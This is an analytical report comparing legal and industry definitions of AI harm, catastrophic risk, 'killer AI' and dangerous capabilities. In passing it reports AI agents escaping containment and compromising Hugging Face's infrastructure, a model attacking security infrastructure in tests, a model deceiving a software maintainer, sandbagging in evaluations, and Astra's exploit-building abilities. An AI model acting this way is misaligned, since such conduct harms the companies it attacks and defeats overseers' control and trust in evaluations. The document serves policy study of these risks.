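The European Commission limits the test to a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so harm may not count when a model competently follows a criminal's instructions. The OECD's definition avoids this gap because it covers "use" as well as malfunction, and its notes explicitly include intentional misuse.

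The Act separately defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act also requires that these effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the other companies and products that use the model. It defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), but gives no figure for either.

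The EU and the International AI Safety Report use "systemic" differently. According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the systemic risks. The International AI Safety Report classifies a terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen as malicious use. Comparing official statements about systemic risk from AI therefore requires checking which meaning they use.

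### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, the date that the New York Law Journal (2025) gave. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

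- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states had considered higher thresholds. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that the earlier New York bill required 100 or more deaths or serious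 injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

"Materially contribute" is a different test from the European one, and neither state defines it. Suppose a model gives a terrorist detailed help that a chemist in the group could also have provided. The attack would have happened without the model, yet the model's contribution could still be material. Both laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". Without that last phrase, a developer could excuse its model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

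Both laws also exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", which presumably covers the Pentagon's lawful use of a model to find targets. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. As a result, these laws overlap very little with the Geneva talks, even when a bank and an air force headquarters use the same model.

SB 53 defines catastrophic *risk*, so an actual event matters mainly if it is a "critical safety incident". This term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury; one injured person is enough for either. The fourth kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour,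 deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed probably don't qualify under California's definition, since it reported no injuries or concealment. In the British test, Claude Mythos 5 did use deception, but against a software maintainer, not its developer. Under the OECD's definitions, each of these events was at least a hazard, and an incident if the intrusion harmed the affected company's property or breached its rights. California's narrower wording limits the number of reports its emergency services office receives, but the office might not hear about events that show what a model can do to people outside the company that developed it.

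California's whistleblower rules put an employee who wants to warn about a smaller model in a better position. Their parallel definition of catastrophic risk, in *Labor Code section 1107*, refers to any "foundation model" of a frontier developer, whether or not it is a frontier model.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Who or what is harmed | Actual or potential harm | Causal wording | Numerical threshold |
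|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI hazard | People, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Potential | "could plausibly lead to" | None |
| OECD, AI incident | As above | Actual | "directly or indirectly leads to" | None |
| OECD, serious AI incident | As above, but a death or serious harm | Actual | "directly or indirectly leads to" | None |
| CSET, AI harm | Any identifiable entity | Both, recorded separately | Direct link to the system's behaviour | None |
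| EU, serious incident | People, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Actual | "directly or indirectly leads to" | None in the Act |
| EU, systemic risk | The EU market, public health, safety, security, rights, society | Both | Risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities | None for harm |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | People and property | Potential | "will materially contribute to" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
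| California and New York, critical safety incident | People and property | Actual, except for deception of the developer | "results in", "causing" or "resulting from" | One injury for some kinds, the figures above for others |

Only the two American laws set a minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage. These thresholds are easy to check and hard to dispute, but a small difference can decide whether an incident qualifies. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no damage qualifies, but one with 50 serious injuries and $990 million of damage does not, because the laws don't allow injuries and damage to be added together. The laws also omit harm to rights and the environment, so an oil spill that injures nobody is measured only by the value of the lost property.

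The figures may also remain unchanged for a long time. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definition of a frontier model, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. Fifty-one injuries is also a low threshold for "catastrophic" by the standards of AI safety. Chin, for instance, uses the word for harm on the scale of several million deaths.

### Sixty injuries and $400 million

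Suppose a general-purpose AI agent, built on a frontier model, runs the pressure controls at a gas plant that supplies a city. The agent misreads a gauge and closes a relief valve, causing an explosion that seriously injures 60 people and does $400 million of damage but kills no one. Assume each law applies where the plant is.

The injuries alone make this both an AI incident and a serious AI incident under the OECD's definitions. It was a serious AI hazard for the few minutes between when the valve closed and the explosion. Whether it was an AI disaster depends on where it happened, since sixty casualties could overwhelm a small town with one clinic, while a large city might cope without outside help. Under CSET's framework, it is tangible AI harm that has occurred, because the agent closed the valve itself.

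The event is also a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. One hospital stay would have been enough to qualify, and the damage to the plant probably would be too. If the agent counts as a high-risk system, its provider must report the incident within 15 days. The limit falls to two days if the disruption to the gas supply is serious and irreversible, and the European Commission treats having to rebuild physical infrastructure as a sign that a disruption is irreversible.

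A single explosion doesn't establish a systemic risk in the EU's sense. The case for systemic risk would be much stronger if the same model ran two hundred plants and tended to misread the same gauge, although it would still be debatable whether the error comes from the model's "high-impact capabilities" or from a lack of them.

The explosion meets California's numerical threshold, since 60 is more than 50 and the damage doesn't also have to reach $1 billion. But it doesn't count as a catastrophic risk that materialized, because the model did none of the three things on the law's list. It didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. Misreading a gauge isn't a cyberattack, and without intent it would hardly be murder or assault if a human had done it. New York's law would give the same result from January.

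The plant's lawyers might still argue that the explosion was a "loss of control" that caused bodily injury, which would make it a critical safety incident. Neither law defines loss of control. The term more naturally means that people can no longer direct or stop a model, and nobody here had tried to. If the explosion did count as a loss of control, the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

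In another version of the case, an AI agent testing another company's security strays into the gas plant's network with nobody watching and shuts the valve. The injuries and damage are the same, but the model has probably carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, although a developer could argue that an attack has to be deliberate. If so, the explosion meets the California and New York definitions, provided that the risk was foreseeable and material. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

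In a third version, a criminal breaks into the plant, using the model to write the code and approving every step. The OECD's definitions still cover the explosion, because they include misuse. It is doubtful that the EU's draft guidance covers it, since the model performed as designed. Under the American laws, the explosion probably doesn't count as a catastrophic risk that materialized, because a human, the attacker, supervised the model throughout. The phrase about human oversight was presumably meant to single out models that act alone, but it also excludes an attack in which the model did most of the work under the criminal's supervision.

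## The 2023 proposal to define "killer AI"

*On Defining "Killer AI"* (Summers and Coronado, 2023) proposes counting the human decisions between a piece of software's output and a death. If there are few enough, the software is directly responsible for the death. The maximum number is higher for graver harms. Under California's law, by contrast, whether an attack is covered can depend on whether a human supervised the model.

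They wrote the proposal as a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They define a killer AI as an AI system that directly leads to physical harm or death, whether "by design or by circumstance". "By circumstance" covers systems that nobody built to hurt people. Their examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and one that someone uses to deliver a bomb. The insurgent's car at the gate, which Lundgren and Wood would not call a weapon, is therefore a killer AI if it hurts anyone.

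Governments had been defining autonomous weapons for more than a decade before the 2023 proposal, so it was the first only in a narrow sense. Summers and Coronado call it "the first known attempt" to define killer AI, and the Mercatus Center's summary of *On Defining "Killer AI"* says there was no previous definition. The proposal is unusual because it tries to cover software that has no body.

Few publications seem to have criticized or used the brief since. Summers restated the definition in an opinion piece for Fox News, and both authors discussed it on a podcast from The Conference Board, a business research group.

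### Physical and virtual systems

Summers and Coronado define a physical system as AI built into hardware that can act on its surroundings, such as a car or a drone. A virtual system is software not designed to do that, such as a recommendation feed or a hiring program, though they also call the software inside a physical system virtual. They consider it obvious that a physical system can kill directly, so they count no steps for it. Software can't perform a physical action, so something else has to inflict the harm.

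Schuett holds that only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm, and defines "physical interaction" as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors. *Embodied AI* (2025) likewise accepts that virtual applications can cause harm, "but not directly in the physical world". On that usage, a virtual killer AI is a contradiction in terms. Summers and Coronado deliberately use "directly" more broadly, which seems reasonable because a feed with millions of users might do far more damage than a robot arm.

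The proposal's distinction between physical systems and other systems treats similar cases differently. A drone that fires only on its operator's order is a physical system, so the operator's decision is not counted. If the same software runs on a laptop and the operator passes its advice to a gun crew, human decisions are counted.

### Reactions and the threshold

Summers and Coronado call the steps "reactions". A reaction is "a sequentially dependent step that requires an external decision-making agency", and it comes between the output of an AI system and the eventual harm. Let r be the number of reactions needed to bring about the harm, s the severity of the potential harm, and T(s) the threshold for that severity. A virtual system is directly responsible if

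r < T(s).

Severity has four classes, from least to most serious:

1. Harm to one or a few people
2. Harm to many
3. Death of one or a few
4. Death of many

The proposal never gives a value for T, but it does limit the possible values somewhat. A system that is only one reaction away from harm is always directly responsible, so even the lowest threshold has to be above 1. The more severe the harm, the more reactions must separate a system from it before the system is no longer directly responsible, so T has to increase with each severity class. The lowest whole numbers that fit are 2, 3, 4 and 5. But 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 also fit, and with those numbers almost any program that played a part in a mass killing would be directly responsible for it.

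The brief describes the threshold as "proportional" to severity, but the severity classes are only a ranking, so class 4 could be twice as bad as class 2 or a thousand times as bad. Thresholds are supposed to vary case by case, and a committee of developers, academics and "sufficiently educated legislators" would decide which class a system belongs in and presumably set T too. The framework is presented as a way to find "the precise point" at which software becomes directly responsible, but it leaves these decisions open.

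Summers and Coronado foresee two objections to the classes. One is that some people would rank injuries to many people above the death of one, because the total harm is greater. They reply that people often recover from injuries but not from death. But some injuries don't heal, and under their ranking a single death is worse than the permanent blinding of ten thousand people.

The other objection is that it is unclear where "few" ends and "many" begins, or how to classify a system that injures many people and kills a few. The paper's response is that this vagueness may be useful, because it forces developers to think about nuance and lets committee members argue from different viewpoints. This is a fair defence of a discussion guide, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know in advance whether a product is a killer AI.

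It is also odd for directness to depend on severity. Suppose two people follow a program's advice in the same number of steps, and one kills a single person while the other kills a hundred. The program could count as directly responsible for the second attack but not the first, although the causal chains are identical. A threshold that rises with severity makes much better sense as a rule for deciding which systems to scrutinize, since regulators have good reason to look further down the chain when more lives are at stake.

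### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. According to Summers and Coronado, the inquest found that Instagram's and Pinterest's algorithms had flooded her social media with a romanticised view of self-harm and suicide, and that the sites therefore "bore some responsibility". They count one reaction, her suicide.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, was more careful in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. He recorded that she died from "an act of self-harm" while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In some circumstances, the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, clips and text, some of which she had not requested. Some of this content romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. Walker thought it likely that the material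 had worsened her already poor mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

That phrase is a legal test. Under *Chapter 15 Conclusions* (2025), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for coroners, an event counts as a cause of death if it probably made a more than minimal, negligible or trivial contribution. The guidance takes this test from judgments that predate the inquest. The test is fairly easy to meet, and a coroner can find that content met it without finding that the person would have lived had they never seen it.

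Walker did not find the companies responsible either, and could not have held them liable, because under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* an inquest must not appear to determine civil liability or the criminal liability of a named person. Summers and Coronado inferred that the companies were responsible. Only one of the six concerns Walker listed mentions algorithms. Most of the others are about missing age checks, the mixing of adult and child content, and parents' lack of access, all of which the companies could have addressed without changing the ranking software.

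Dyer (2022) reported in *Social media content contributed to teenager's death* that Walker also did not classify the death as suicide. The guidance allows that conclusion only if the person probably intended to die. Intent affects the count of reactions, because a reaction requires a decision. Summers and Coronado don't count Molly's distress as a reaction, since she didn't choose it. They expect readers to object that a psychological state should count separately, and reply that it may be "induced against one's will". Their reply is consistent with requiring a decision, but her illness may have affected the final act as well. If that act wasn't a free choice, the count falls from one to zero. The feed is below the threshold either way, but in a closer case, whether a system meets the threshold could depend on how freely the person acted.

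Summers and Coronado stop counting reactions when they compare this death with a hypothetical terrorist attack. In their example, a troubled person reads propaganda in a feed, becomes radicalised, and plans and carries out an attack. This seems to involve two reactions and a possible class 4 harm, so the feed would be directly responsible under any thresholds that fit their remarks. Yet they hold that its responsibility depends largely on how much human agency went into the attack. They also suggest, without evidence, that a potential terrorist's mental state is likely to be "more complex" than a suicidal person's.

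### Forty thousand candidate molecules

In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported an experiment with a program for designing medicines. The program normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but the researchers made it seek them out. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. Summers and Coronado call these "possible chemical weapons" and write that any one of them might be used in an attack.

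This goes too far, because the researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, or assess whether anyone could make them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, correctly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program but did not show that these particular molecules are toxic.

Summers and Coronado count two reactions before anyone could be hurt, since someone has to make a weapon and someone has to use it. Because many people might die, the threshold is at its highest, and two reactions would be too few to exempt the program from the definition.

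The most important human decision in this case was to turn a medical tool towards poisons. The framework excludes that decision because it came before the output, and only what happens afterwards counts. It therefore gives the same result for a program that produces dangerous molecules unprompted and for one that produces them only after an expert has reworked its goals. Summers and Coronado ask, but do not answer, when a user's actions become the determining factor and whether the maker of the original model, a later developer or the end user should be held responsible for misuse.

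Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponised AI doesn't depend on a count. It includes systems that materially reduce the skill, time or resources someone needs to cause harm. This seems a better test for the molecules, because a list of them might save an expert months of work or be useless to an amateur, although two reactions would remain in both cases.

### Counting the same steps differently

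Summers and Coronado admit that one could keep dividing any step forever. Making a chemical weapon, for example, involves acquiring materials, finding a laboratory and hiring staff, and each of these tasks has its own parts. They therefore count sub-steps as one reaction if none of them has to come before another. Acquiring materials and finding a laboratory can happen in either order, so they belong to the same reaction. Using the weapon is a separate reaction because the weapon has to be made first.

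For a fixed list of sub-steps, this rule gives a definite minimum. Suppose an arrow runs from each sub-step to every other sub-step that has to wait for it. The smallest number of groups the sub-steps can be divided into, with no arrows inside any group, equals the number of sub-steps on the longest chain of arrows.

But the rule leads to a different answer from the authors' own. Acquiring materials and making a weapon must be separate reactions, because nobody can make a weapon from materials they don't have. The longest chain is therefore acquire, make, use, which is three reactions, not two. Somebody also has to choose one of the 40,000 candidates first, which makes four. If the attackers test the weapon before using it, the count is five, and under the lowest possible thresholds the program is cleared.

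The list of sub-steps isn't fixed, either. Splitting a sub-step on the longest chain in two adds one to the count. A developer's lawyer would want a long list and a victim's lawyer a short one, and the rule doesn't determine which is right. Counting only separate decisions might help, but that number could also vary, since one attacker could decide everything in an evening and another could reconsider before every stage.

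It is also unclear whether to count the reactions that the harm requires or the user's actual reactions, since Summers and Coronado write both. On the second reading, the software is less responsible if an attacker takes more steps than necessary.

A feed is harder still, because it has no single output. The proposal describes it as watching what users look at and adjusting what it shows them. A user who sees a depressing post and opens the app again the next day has made a decision that depends on the first output and leads to the next. One reaction follows if the output is the last post, but there may be hundreds if it is the first. Treating months of posts as one output would bring the count back to one, but the framework would then also need a rule for counting outputs.

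| Case | A low count | A higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car hits a pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| Molly Russell | 1: the final act | Many, if each return to the feed counts |
| Toxic-molecule model | 2: make, use | 5: choose, acquire, make, test, use |
| Targeting software such as Maven | 1: an officer approves the strike | 3: an analyst picks the target, a specialist matches a weapon, a commander gives the order |

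Maven would be directly responsible for a strike it led to, whichever count is used, because both counts are below the lowest threshold that could apply to many deaths. The main definitions of autonomous weapons, however, exclude Maven.

### "But for" and proximate cause

Summers and Coronado say they took inspiration from the legal idea of proximate cause, which they mistakenly sum up as "but for this act, the injury would not have occurred". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Causation* (2016) explains that the "but for" test establishes actual cause, and that a claimant has to prove proximate cause as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same two stages, in which lawyers first use counterfactuals to find out what contributed to the harm, and then limit how far back responsibility reaches. For example, in the old saying about a kingdom lost for want of a nail, the missing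 nail passes the "but for" test, but no court would hold the blacksmith liable for the loss of the kingdom.

This confusion matters because counting reactions is a version of the second stage, and r < T(s) contains no test for the first. Suppose a poisoner asks a chatbot for advice, ignores the answer and uses a method from an old book. Very few decisions separate the answer from the death, yet the answer made no difference. The words "lead to" in the definition presumably exclude this case, but they then need their own causal test, which would face the same problems as formal accounts of causation. The Molly Russell case wouldn't clearly pass a "but for" test, since the coroner found only a contribution to her death.

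Even in the second stage, the number of steps may be the wrong test. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that causal chains break because nearer causes are sufficient to "absorb responsibility", not because the original cause is too remote. On that view, a single decision can break the chain if the person making it knows what they are doing, while a courier who unknowingly delivers a poisoned parcel would presumably absorb very little responsibility. Summers and Coronado would count one reaction in each case. They mention that an AI system may recruit the human who acts for it, as they say GPT-4 did. A system that tricked several people in a row would add reactions to the count and so might no longer count as killer AI.

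Humanitarian law also has a test based on the number of causal steps. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* interprets "direct" as meaning that the harm is caused "in one causal step". Designing or producing weapons is normally indirect participation, unless the work is an integral part of a specific military operation. Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, calls the single-step requirement questionable and the guidance too narrow, since it could exclude someone who buys materials for suicide vests.

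The ICRC's limit stays the same however severe the harm. But some of the experts it consulted doubted that weapons scientists should keep their protection in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Summers and Coronado have much the same intuition. The ICRC has a stronger reason to be strict than they do, because calling a civilian's act direct allows soldiers to shoot that civilian, while calling a program's role direct may only lead to an inspection.

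Whatever the count, a court couldn't hold the program itself liable, although Summers and Coronado write as if it could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. Causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, since an owner may be liable for a dangerous dog's bite. Summers and Coronado ask whether liability should fall on legislators, deployers, developers or users, but the threshold doesn't settle the question.

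### Before anyone is hurt

"Directly lead to" can refer to harm that has happened or harm that could happen. On the first reading, the toxic-molecule program is not a killer AI because it has hurt nobody, and a regulator has to wait until someone is hurt. Summers and Coronado clearly want to cover potential harm too, since they refer to "potential" severity and "potential Killer AIs" and want the committee to consider how people might misuse a system. The Fox News article describes the framework as a way to assess systems for their potential to cause harm, but restates the definition as systems that "directly cause" it.

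The second reading covers too much because, like the OECD's definition of a hazard, it sets no minimum probability of harm. A chatbot would qualify because it could give dangerous advice to someone who then follows it.

Under the ICRC's guidance, an act can be direct participation in hostilities without causing harm, as long as harm was objectively likely. Schmitt agrees, because it would be absurd to say that a civilian who shot at a soldier and missed had not taken part. Adding "likely" to the killer AI definition would exclude most chatbots but still cover a drone that hasn't fired yet. The committee would then have to estimate the probability of harm for every system, which is difficult for software with millions of users and many purposes.

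The definition also leaves unclear what "system" refers to after an accident. If one self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the killer AI might be that car, every car with the same software, or the company's whole product line. The definition includes no comparison with human drivers, so a car that halved road deaths would still count as killer AI.

### When no human step is left

In July 2023, Summers and Coronado wrote that, for the virtual systems they were considering, the agent behind each reaction had to be a human. They recognized that this might change, citing AutoGPT, an early program that took a goal from its user, set its own tasks and carried them out. They concluded that such systems need the same scrutiny as other killer AIs, but they didn't change the count.

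An agent that closes a valve at a gas plant without asking anybody has r = 0. Zero is below every possible threshold, so the agent counts as directly responsible for any physical harm that follows. That is probably right for the gas plant. A scheduling agent that cancels a patient's appointment also counts as directly responsible if the patient's illness gets worse as a result, because here too no outside decision comes between the system's action and the harm.

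Including decisions by other AI systems could raise the count. The brief first defines a reaction as a human action, but later allows the decision-maker to be a robot or "some subsequent AI system". If other AI systems count, a developer could divide one agent into six that pass the task along, and claim five reactions where there had been none. If they don't count, r stays at zero even when agents from many separate companies took part.

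In July 2026, according to LawAI (2026), OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unless the breach physically injured somebody, those agents are not killer AIs on the stricter reading. On the looser reading they could be, but so could the scheduling agent. The formula can't rank one above the other, because severity affects the result only through T(s), and when r is zero, every value of T gives the same result.

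## Dangerous capabilities as a way to pick out hazardous systems

The companies that train the most advanced AI models classify them by what they could do, even if they haven't hurt anyone. A dangerous capability is a skill that could lead to serious harm, whether a person misuses it or the model uses it harmfully unprompted. Unlike the killer AI formula, this approach can rank an agent that breaks into well-defended computers as more hazardous than one that cancels a patient's appointment.

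### Capability and propensity

Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes gave an early statement of the approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They observed that the usual ways of building general-purpose AI tend to produce harmful capabilities along with useful ones. They wanted developers to run dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to use those capabilities for harm.

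Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This rule puts a model that almost never misbehaves in the same class as an equally capable one that often does. That makes sense for misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention. It is also a cautious rule for accidents, since a little retraining can change how a model behaves.

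But a more capable model can behave better than a less capable one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. The tests used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that OpenAI's agents were running when they compromised the company Hugging Face. With no production safeguards in place, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did.

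OpenAI nevertheless puts Astra in a higher danger class than Sol. That ranking is right if the concern is criminals using the models. A company choosing which model to leave running unattended might worry more about Sol, although a clean record in tests is limited evidence because a model may behave differently outside them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, classifies models by capability alone in the areas it tracks most closely. It considers evidence that a model is well aligned only afterwards, as one possible safeguard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that estimating how likely a capability is to cause harm also requires assessing the model's propensities. It calls the science of measuring capabilities and propensities "nascent", and notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities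 only after release.

### What it is to have a capability

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) offer a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They spend much of the paper explaining what trying could mean for software.

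The "if" distinguishes refusing from being unable. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent hasn't tried, so its refusal is no evidence that it couldn't. The "if" also means that a model can have a capability nobody ever uses. "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, such as guessing a password once.

Anyone who applies the analysis still has to decide which conditions to hold fixed. A good swimmer can't swim in handcuffs, but we don't usually conclude that the swimmer lacks the ability. If a model can attack a server only when it is connected to a debugging tool, whether the model itself has the capability, or only the combination of model and tool does, depends on what counts as normal equipment. Whether something counts as harm depends on the baseline in a similar way.

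Reliability can also be too strict a test of dangerous capability, because a system that usually fails can still do harm if it can keep trying without being caught. A surgeon who succeeds in one operation out of fifty can't usefully do the operation, but a burglar who can open one lock in fifty is a threat to the whole street if he can try doors all night undetected.

### Prompts, tools, access and effort

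Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out a model's full ability. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model by testing a version that rarely refuses, at the model's highest settings and with the best available supporting software. If the company plans to release the weights, testers may also need to retrain the model, because outsiders could do the same. OpenAI still treats the results of any single round of testing as a "lower bound" on what people might later get out of the model.

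Tests have fallen short of this standard. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to its safety policy that in 2024 it found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting the model reason in writing before it answers and taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. A model might also do worse in a test than in real conditions, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by finding tests that overcome the problem, or by assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's true ability.

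An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company calls a model dangerous if it has at least an even chance of breaking into a test server within a set number of attempts. From a simple prompt, the model succeeds in 2% of attempts. With a debugging tool it succeeds in 10%, and with the tool and safeguards that block nine requests in ten at random, in 1%. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

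1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How people use the model | Success per attempt | Chance within 20 attempts | Chance within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 2% | 33% (below threshold) | 87% (dangerous) |
| With a debugging tool | 10% | 88% (dangerous) | Over 99.9% (dangerous) |
| With the tool and safeguards | 1% | 18% (below threshold) | 63% (dangerous) |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Testers who made 20 attempts without the tool would clear the model, but a more patient attacker would probably succeed. The last row may understate the effect of safeguards, since a company could close an account after a few dozen blocked requests. However, someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards, and the second row would then apply.

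### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's classification of Astra raised similar questions. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

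In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the level "with the right tools and access". In expert-led tests, the model had used unknown flaws to build an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

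Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned that material from the benchmark had contaminated the result. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The published results are for the configuration available to customers in Daybreak Blue, a restricted-access programme. In its default configuration, the model is harder to misuse, and it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards.

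The security company Irregular tested the same model and reached a more moderate conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved every individual challenge in simulating network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of those in evading detection, about the same as Sol. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

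These findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have used different targets and meant different things by "hardened". But the threshold depends on what "hardened" means. If it means the browsers and operating systems that careful organisations use, OpenAI had good grounds for its decision. If it means the best-defended systems in existence, a reader could conclude from Irregular's results that Astra falls short of the threshold.

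It seems sensible to classify the model in its most capable realistic configuration and then assess the default version separately. Otherwise a company could move its model into a lower class by adding a filter, even though the filter would protect nobody if the weights leaked. The chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons similarly read "capable of" without regard to a weapon's design or primary function.

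### Uplift and its baseline

Several thresholds are about uplift, the added ability that a model gives a person. Testers can measure it by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use the model, and comparing their success rates. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that testers need to measure how much closer a capability brings a particular actor to a specified harm, because completing an impressive task doesn't by itself make a capability dangerous. For instance, a model can give sophisticated advice about laboratory work, but it can't replace the biological materials and the physical experiments.

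Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as the model. The list of toxic molecules, for example, might help an expert but not an amateur.

Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold for new kinds of weapon if it could let a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist whom the team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires only that a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and gives no baseline.

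The baseline date makes a large difference. Suppose that novices with 2021 tools have a 1% chance of making a working weapon, and that each of ten successive models adds two percentage points. The tenth model then adds twenty points over the 2021 tools but only two over the ninth model. A developer that measured each model against whatever was already on the market could release all ten without noticing anything alarming.

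A fixed baseline has the opposite drawback. More and more ordinary models will exceed a 2021 baseline as time passes, and withholding one of them achieves little if a rival's model offers the same help. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards when another developer has released a comparably capable model without comparable protections, as long as the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This seems the right way to take competitors into account, because a dangerous model still counts as dangerous and only the company's response to it changes.

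Uplift is a poor measure when a model works alone, because there may be no person whose success rates with and without the model could be compared. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity instead refers to what the model can do by itself.

### The developers' thresholds compared

Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, in effect from July 2026. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying version 2 to Astra in September.

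| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
| New weapons | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts | Critical: enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without people |
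| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: as applied to Astra |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
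| Misaligned AI | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge | No tracked threshold, but related abilities are under study |

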